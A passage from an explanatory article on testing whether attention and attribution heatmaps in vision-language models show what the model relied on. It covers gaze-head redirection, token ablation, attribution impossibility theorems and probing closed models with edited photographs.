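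This kind of failure makes similarity maps risky. Based on theoretical analysis and experiments with ColPali's maps, Zimmermann and Boussard advise against relying on such maps alone. They propose a method that traces how a model accumulates evidence from patches, along with a dataset for scoring how well methods locate the right patch. But we can't infer how often TAM's maps fail from the failures of ColPali's maps.

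### Redirecting the attention of 100 heads

If a group of heads controls which part of the picture a model describes, moving their attention should change the description. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads. They joined six comic panels into one wide picture and asked about each panel in turn. A head's gaze score is

$$\text{gaze} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

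where *A*<sub>k,k</sub> is the attention the head gives to panel *k* when the question is about panel *k*, averaged over 500 strips. A head scores high only if it gives a lot of attention to the picture and moves that attention to the right panel. Gandikota and Bau call the 100 heads with the highest scores gaze heads. When the model described a strip freely, their attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

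That movement is only a correlation, so they intervened. They added a constant δ to each gaze head's pre-softmax scores for one panel and subtracted it from the scores for the others. They then asked a general question about the strip and had another model judge which panel the answer described (chance is 16.7%).

| Heads redirected | Answers that described the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
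| 100 other heads from layers 20 to 35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Redirecting every head made the model write nonsense. The result for other heads depended on how Gandikota and Bau chose them. When they drew from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores, the success rate rose to 38.6%, still far below the gaze heads' rate. Rewording the question lowered the gaze heads' success rate to between 64.7% and 83.1%.

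The intervention is also stronger than it sounds. In an invented example, a head gives 60% of its weight to text, 10% to the chosen panel and 30% to the others. Setting δ = 1 raises the chosen panel's share to 28%, and δ = 10 raises it to more than 99.9%. Gandikota and Bau write that they leave attention to text untouched, but if the softmax covers all positions as usual, the text also loses nearly all its weight at δ = 10. The reported success rate was 33.2% with δ = 1 and 79.8% with δ = 10. The heads can evidently control which region the model describes, but ordinary attention never shifts this abruptly, so their normal influence may be smaller.

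The effect also appeared in photographs. Gandikota and Bau directed the gaze heads at one object's bounding box in a COCO photograph and asked about the main object in "this part of the image", without saying which part. The model named the chosen object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they redirected other heads. For small objects, the figures were 61.7% and 18.6%.

For the banana-tree photograph, one could direct the gaze heads at the bananas after "A" and record the probability of "cat". A drop in that probability would show that these heads can steer the caption away from the cat. To test whether the word "cat" depended on their attention to the cat, one would have to block only their attention weights on the cat.

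The mechanism doesn't appear in every model family. Qwen2-VL, Ovis1.5, InternVL3.5 and the other sizes of Qwen3-VL reached 63% to 73%. LLaVA-1.5-13B reached 39.0%, LLaVA-NeXT-7B 35.3% and Bunny-3B 8.3%, and Gandikota and Bau conclude that these three have no comparable set of heads. They hypothesize that this is because the three models kept their vision encoders frozen during training. LLaVA-1.5-13B may have a weaker version of the mechanism, since its 39.0% is well above the 13.8% for its other heads.

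LLaVA-1.5 does have heads that carry information about objects. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found them by running each model on a photograph and on a copy without the object, then copying one head's output from the first run into the second. They measured each head's contribution as

$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

where *P* is the perplexity of the correct answer, which for a single token is 1 divided by its probability. Most heads scored close to 0. The exceptions in LLaVA-1.5 were mainly in layers 11 to 16.

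Measuring the effect in perplexity can exaggerate a head's share of it. Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.8 with the object, 0.1 without it, and 0.2 after copying one head's output. The perplexities are 1.25, 10 and 5, so the formula attributes (10 − 5)/(10 − 1.25), or 57%, of the effect to the head, although copying its output restored only 14% of the lost probability.

### Heads that let the picture override common sense

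Attention from suitable heads can also pick out important patches better than gradients do. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) used pictures that contradict common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun. Given only the words "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a 78% probability. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%.

The 20 heads whose output at the last position most favoured the answer in the picture gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with 22% for an average head. Weakening these heads' attention to the image and strengthening the text attention of 20 heads that favoured the common-sense answer raised the share of common-sense answers from 27% to as much as 74%. At the highest setting, however, the intervention multiplies the image weights by −2, so the heads subtract information they would normally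 add, which is a much larger change than switching them off.

Ortu and colleagues then ranked the patches by the attention of the 20 picture-favouring heads and set the highest-ranked visual tokens to zero. As they zeroed more tokens, common-sense answers rose to around 80%. Zeroing the tokens with the largest gradients had a smaller effect, and zeroing random tokens had very little. In this test, the attention map was better than the gradient map at finding patches the model relied on. The comparison may have favoured the attention map, because the researchers chose the heads for this kind of conflict and plain gradient magnitude is a fairly weak method.

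The locations the maps highlight give less clear support. In 20 pictures, the researchers divided the average attention on the object that contradicted common sense by the average attention on the background. In Gemma3, the median ratio was 4.41 for the selected heads and 1.74 for gradients. In LLaVA-NeXT, the two ratios were close, at 2.05 and 1.88.

These heads might not matter for an ordinary cat. Ortu and colleagues switched off the heads' attention to the image and asked the models whether an object was present. Accuracy stayed at 84% for Gemma3 and 87% for LLaVA-NeXT, but fell to 50% without the picture. They conclude that ordinary visual processing doesn't involve the heads. That goes a little too far, because other heads may have supplied the same information, and probabilities can fall without changing accuracy. Still, the result is a good reason to test these 20 heads on the word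 "cat" before using them to explain it.

### Which attention maps have causal support

The rule for selecting heads makes a large difference. Gandikota and Bau ran the same redirection test on Qwen3-VL-8B using heads chosen by two older rules. One rule picks heads that give unusually high attention to the image. The other, from the group that described attention sinks, picks heads with compact attention, as in the three-head maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

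| Heads redirected | Gaze score | High image attention | Compact attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% |
| Top 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% |

All three sets of 100 heads can steer the model, but with only ten heads, choosing those with high image attention works no better than the control. Any two of the top-ten sets share just one head. So two heatmaps can both come from "heads that look at the image" and still be made from almost entirely different heads.

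In the model families where the intervention works, gaze heads have the best causal support as a guide to which region a model is describing. That support is for the heads as a group, and nobody has yet shown that a map averaged over them ranks individual patches correctly for one word. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* does provide evidence from patch removal for the heads it studies, but only when the picture conflicts with common sense.

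The evidence is weaker for the three-head map of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The effect of redirecting 100 heads in another model is little evidence about three heads in this one, and a model may use different heads to find an object than to recognise it. Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared the ten heads that contributed most to each of those tasks and found only two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL3.5. There is no comparable evidence for an average over all heads and layers, because it includes heads that make little difference and attention to sinks.

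An attention map of "cat" from LLaVA-1.5 therefore needs its own token ablation. One would keep "A" fixed, replace the highlighted tokens with the average, and measure how much the probability of "cat" falls. One would then repeat this with an equally large block on the bananas and compare the two drops.

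## What can a map that passes these tests still not show?

Suppose the map for "cat" has passed. It changes when someone randomizes the model or asks about another word. Replacing the cat or ablating its tokens makes "cat" much less likely, and doing the same to the bananas doesn't. This is good evidence that the model relied on the part of the photograph where the cat sits, but it doesn't show which features of the cat mattered or whether the model names animals reliably.

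### Ears, fur or collar?

A patch at the tip of the cat's ear contains part of an outline, some fur, a colour and perhaps a bit of leaf. A high score for the patch doesn't show which of these the model used, and neither does painting over the patch, because that removes all of them at once. Smaller patches would help separate the ears from a collar, but not the colour of the fur from its texture, because both cover the whole cat.

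To separate them, one has to change a single property and leave the others alone. For the banana-tree photograph, these edits would be a reasonable start:

| Edit | What it would suggest if "cat" became less likely |
|---|---|
| Round off the ears | The shape of the ears matters |
| Smooth out the fur, keeping its colour and the cat's outline | The texture matters |
| Cut the cat's area into small squares and shuffle them | The outline or the arrangement of parts matters, since the fur is still there |
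| Remove the collar, if there is one | The collar matters |
| Put a fox in the same place and pose | The model needs more than a furry animal with pointed ears |

As before, "A" stays fixed, and the edited image is compared with a copy that the editor reproduced without the change. Some edits also have to be tested together. Suppose "cat" has a probability of 0.62 in the original, 0.58 with rounded ears, 0.57 with smooth fur and 0.12 with both. Someone who tried only one edit at a time would conclude that neither the ears nor the fur mattered much.

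The reverse edit, adding a collar to the fox, is also worth trying. Removing the collar from the cat may change nothing, because the cat's face is enough. Adding one to the fox could still make "cat" more likely, which would show that the model treats collars as a sign of cats.

The fox also tests something that no map of the original photograph can. Imagine two models that both give "cat" a probability of 0.62 for the cat, and 0.05 when someone paints over it. Their heatmaps are identical. Shown the fox, they give these invented probabilities:

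| | "cat" | "fox" |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Second model | 0.55 | 0.04 |

Both models relied on the animal, but only the first can tell a cat from a fox. One fox isn't enough to establish this, because a fox in a banana tree is unusual and the model might be responding to that. A fairer test would use several foxes and several other cats, including some in ordinary places.

A region can even matter to the model without containing any sign of a cat. Suppose the brightness of a patch on the cat depends on the fur and on the light in the scene, while a patch of sky shows only the light. A model could subtract one from the other:

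$$\text{score} = (\text{fur} + \text{light}) - \text{light} = \text{fur}$$

Brightening only the sky would lower this score, so a faithful map should mark the sky, and changing the sky would confirm that the model relied on it. But the sky is just as bright when there is no cat, so its brightness alone is not evidence of a cat. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) lists many methods that give importance to suppressor variables, including gradients, integrated gradients and pixel flipping, a close relative of the deletion test. I wouldn't call that an error if the aim is to measure reliance, because the model does use the sky. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model associates bright skies with cats.

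### A focused map and a wrong answer

In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether three open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, answer correctly more often when their attention heatmap is a single compact blob. Most questions asked whether an object was present, how many objects there were or how they were arranged, and a small set was open-ended.

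For each layer, the researchers averaged the attention maps over all heads and all answer tokens. They kept the patches that made up the top 30% of the attention and counted how many separate clusters these formed. Across 3,090 samples, the correlation between the number of extra clusters and correctness was 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036). How widely the attention was spread also had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.012).

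The title claims more than these two measures can support, because neither uses the object's location. A tight blob on a leaf counts the same as a tight blob on the cat. The result is evidence against treating sharpness as a sign of correctness.

Even for sharpness, the test is limited because it averages over all heads, which includes attention sinks and could hide the signal from a few informative heads. The researchers partly addressed this by selecting the heads that contributed most to the output, but attention features still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness. They also trained a small neural network on the averaged maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it would rank the correct one higher 72.5% of the time, versus 50% by chance. The maps therefore contain some information about correctness, though probably not in a form that a person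 would notice.

Pooling the questions may also have hidden a relationship between compact attention and correct answers. About a third of the questions asked for a count, and a good map for counting three objects should have three clusters. If compact attention helps with questions about one object and hurts with questions about several, the two effects could cancel. In one example, the map for a picture of three baseball players had three clusters, but the model answered "Four" with 92% confidence.

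It's also unclear which models' answers the correlation covers. The figure of 3,090 matches the number of questions in the three test sets, but three models answering every question would have produced 9,270 answers. Mann and colleagues instead report more than 50,000 samples in their conference abstract.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, a companion paper by Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), reports that Qwen2-VL's 28.8% accuracy is for counting questions only, and that the same model scored 87.4% on questions about whether an object was present. So the model wasn't generally failing, but its 28.8% shouldn't be compared with the other two models' accuracies, because the three models weren't all tested on the same task.

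Mann and colleagues then masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma, and they concluded that attention is causally necessary. But neither paper reports the effect of masking a random 30% of patches. This is a little surprising, because Mann and colleagues did run a random control when they switched off individual neurons.

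That control could have changed the conclusion. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) masked random patches while testing how well LLaVA-NeXT-7B reads text in photographs. The reported gains imply that the unaided model got less than 12% of the answers right with 30% of the patches masked. Masking spoils text unusually easily because a hole can fall on any letter, so this figure doesn't carry over to questions about cats and chairs. Still, losing 30% of a picture can do a lot of damage wherever the holes are. The 8.2 points show that LLaVA needed something in the masked patches, but not that it needed those patches more than others.

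One of their examples shows that a heatmap can leave out what the model recognized in a region, and that focused attention can accompany a wrong answer. The photograph shows a dog on a surfboard, wearing a red collar. When asked whether the dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma answered "No" with a probability of 54.6%. Its attention formed a single cluster and was among the most focused 15% in the dataset, but the heatmap did not show that the model was close to undecided.

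Mann and colleagues also report that 15% of the failures they analysed had "perfect" attention, focused on the relevant object. They don't give the share of correct answers with perfect attention, which we would need to judge whether such a map should raise our confidence in an answer. If that share were also 15%, the map would be worthless as a sign of correctness. If it were 60%, the map would be quite useful, because perfect attention would be four times as common among correct answers as among failures.

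### Attending to the right evidence

*Seeing but Not Believing* uses data in which people drew boxes around the evidence for each answer, such as a line of text on a receipt. In the models' deeper layers, patches inside the box received much more attention than patches outside it, whether the answer was right or wrong. A map can therefore highlight the correct evidence even when the model's answer is wrong.

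Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often perceived the evidence and failed to use it. Attention to a box can't establish that by itself, since a head can draw information from a line of text too blurred for the vision encoder to read. They have better evidence from an intervention. They selected the layers whose attention best matched the human boxes, using about 100 examples, and dimmed the parts of each picture that those layers attended to least. Then they asked the question again. These are the average shares of exactly correct answers on four sets of questions:

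| Model | Original picture | Dimmed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3% | 75.8% |
| Gemma3 4B | 56.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemma3 27B | 69.3% | 75.3% |

The dimming added no detail to the evidence, so in the corrected cases the original picture already contained enough information for the right answer. Where the highlights fall also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues compared their method on all four models with two others that highlight parts of the picture, and the better a method's highlights matched the human boxes, the more it helped.

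But the improvement doesn't settle whether the model first failed to perceive the evidence or failed to use it. The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so dimming the background also changes what the encoder passes on about the evidence. The improvement may have come from reading the text more accurately, rather than from using text the model had already read. Ablating only the background's visual tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

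The table leaves out four other models, from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 families. Liu and colleagues had technical trouble extracting these models' attention, so they used Qwen2.5-VL to decide what to dim. The four models improved too, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved more than any other model, by 11.1 points. That result is useful for improving answers, but it is not evidence of what LLaVA-NeXT itself had attended to.

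Mann and colleagues predicted correctness better by asking the model each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The share of answers that agreed had a correlation of 0.429 with correctness, and when all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. But a model can give the same wrong answer ten times, for example because its language prior favours that answer.

They also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors. Given one correct and one wrong answer about whether an object was present, the classifier for Qwen2-VL would rank the correct one higher 97.1% of the time. For a single photograph of a cat, though, it's quicker to check the caption by looking at the photograph. I'd treat these figures with some caution because *Visuals Lie* gives all three models exactly the same scores on two different question sets, while the companion paper gives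 PaliGemma 0.834 instead of 0.738 on one of them.

### Scores that add up

Some methods have mathematical properties that seem to guarantee a sensible explanation. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, studied methods with two such properties. A method is complete if the scores φ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this picture and its average output for a set of baseline pictures:

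$$\sum_j \varphi_j = f(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{x}_{\text{baseline}})]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model's output is the sum of two functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those functions. Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which gives each feature its average contribution over all the orders in which features could be added.

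The theorem concerns questions about how the model behaves near the picture, such as whether slightly dimming a region would raise or lower the score for "cat". Suppose someone has a rule for answering "raise" or "lower" from the heatmap's scores. Its sensitivity is how often it correctly answers "raise", and its specificity is how often it correctly answers "lower", each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

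$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves 1, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. The model must come from a class flexible enough that its behaviour near the picture can vary while its behaviour elsewhere compensates, which neural networks easily satisfy. The baseline must also reach beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the picture, as a blank image does. With one feature, the reason is easy to see. Let the feature be the brightness of the cat, from 0 in the blank baseline to 1 in the photograph, and take two invented models:

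| Brightness | Model A's score for "cat" | Model B's score for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

Completeness forces the feature's score to be 5 − 1 = 4 for both models. But dimming the cat slightly makes "cat" less likely in model A and more likely in model B, and the score doesn't show this difference.

In that example, the score does at least give the effect of removing the cat completely. With two features it needn't do even that. Let *h* and *b* run from 0 (blank) to 1 (visible) for the cat's head and body:

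| Model's output | Head's score | Body's score | Drop when only the head is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* + *b* − *hb* (either part is enough) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (*h* + *b*)/2 (each part adds half) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *hb* (both parts are needed) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients and SHAP both give these scores, so all three models get the same heatmap, even though removing the head would distinguish them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate scores fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring features in groups can work where separate scores can't. Here, a group score of 1 for the head and body together would correctly predict the effect of removing both, but it still wouldn't show which of the three models produced the heatmap.

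The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that every integrated-gradients map is misleading. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found results close to guessing in experiments on image data, which suggests that the problem can occur in practice.

The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the picture, or LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies. None of these methods is both complete and linear. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* doesn't discuss the maps that people most often draw for captions, and the theorem doesn't cover those either. Attention weights add up to 1 whatever the score for "cat" is, Grad-CAM and TAM set negative values to zero, and EAGLE is safest to read as a ranking. Being outside the theorem doesn't make any of these methods reliable.

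Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly instead. With enough outputs for altered versions of the picture, one can learn how the model behaves on similar pictures. Painting over the cat and recording the probability of "cat" is one such query, but it shows only the effect of that particular change.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) reports that altering an image can change a CLIP-type model's explanation map while its prediction stays the same. A map that passed on one copy of a photograph should therefore be tested again on a copy from another source.

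### Larger and closed models

Most tests of these maps used open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, such as Qwen2-VL-2B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. Exceptions include LLaVA-1.5-13B in the token ablation experiments and models with up to 32 billion parameters in *Seeing but Not Believing*, whose results suggest that a method for making maps may not work equally well on a larger model.

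Liu and colleagues measured how often a patch inside the human evidence box would rank above a patch outside it, where guessing gives 50%. They did this for attention averaged over all layers and for their own method, which uses selected layers:

| Model | All layers | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 4B | 59.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 61.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.5% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 57.0% | 79.1% |

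The two Gemma models barely differ. For Qwen, the average over all layers was a mediocre guide to location in the smaller model and not much better than guessing in the larger one. These figures measure location, so they don't show whether reliance on the highlighted patches also changes with size. Finding out would require repeating the removal tests on the larger models.

Closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, are harder to test. Attention, gradient and projection maps all require access to the model's internals. A deletion test needs only the probability of "cat" and a way to hold "A" fixed, but a service may provide neither. Closed models can still be tested by comparing their answers on original and edited photographs, as Guo and colleagues did. Mann and colleagues' statement that closed models are "not testable without internals" is therefore true of their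 own measurements, but not of testing in general.

An outsider could do something similar for "cat" by asking for many captions of each picture and counting how many mention a cat. A few dozen captions of each picture would be enough to detect a large effect, such as the share falling from 62% to 5% after someone replaced the cat with a parrot. Smaller effects require more captions, because with 100 captions the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Detecting a fall from 62% to 55% with 80% probability would take around 770 captions of each picture.

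Building a whole map this way would take 6,400 captions for one word, at 100 captions for each of 64 regions, and most single regions would have effects too small to detect. It takes fewer captions to compute the map on an open model and use it to choose which regions to remove for the closed one. The map is then a guess about the closed model, and any evidence that the closed model relied on the cat comes from how its captions change when those regions are removed.
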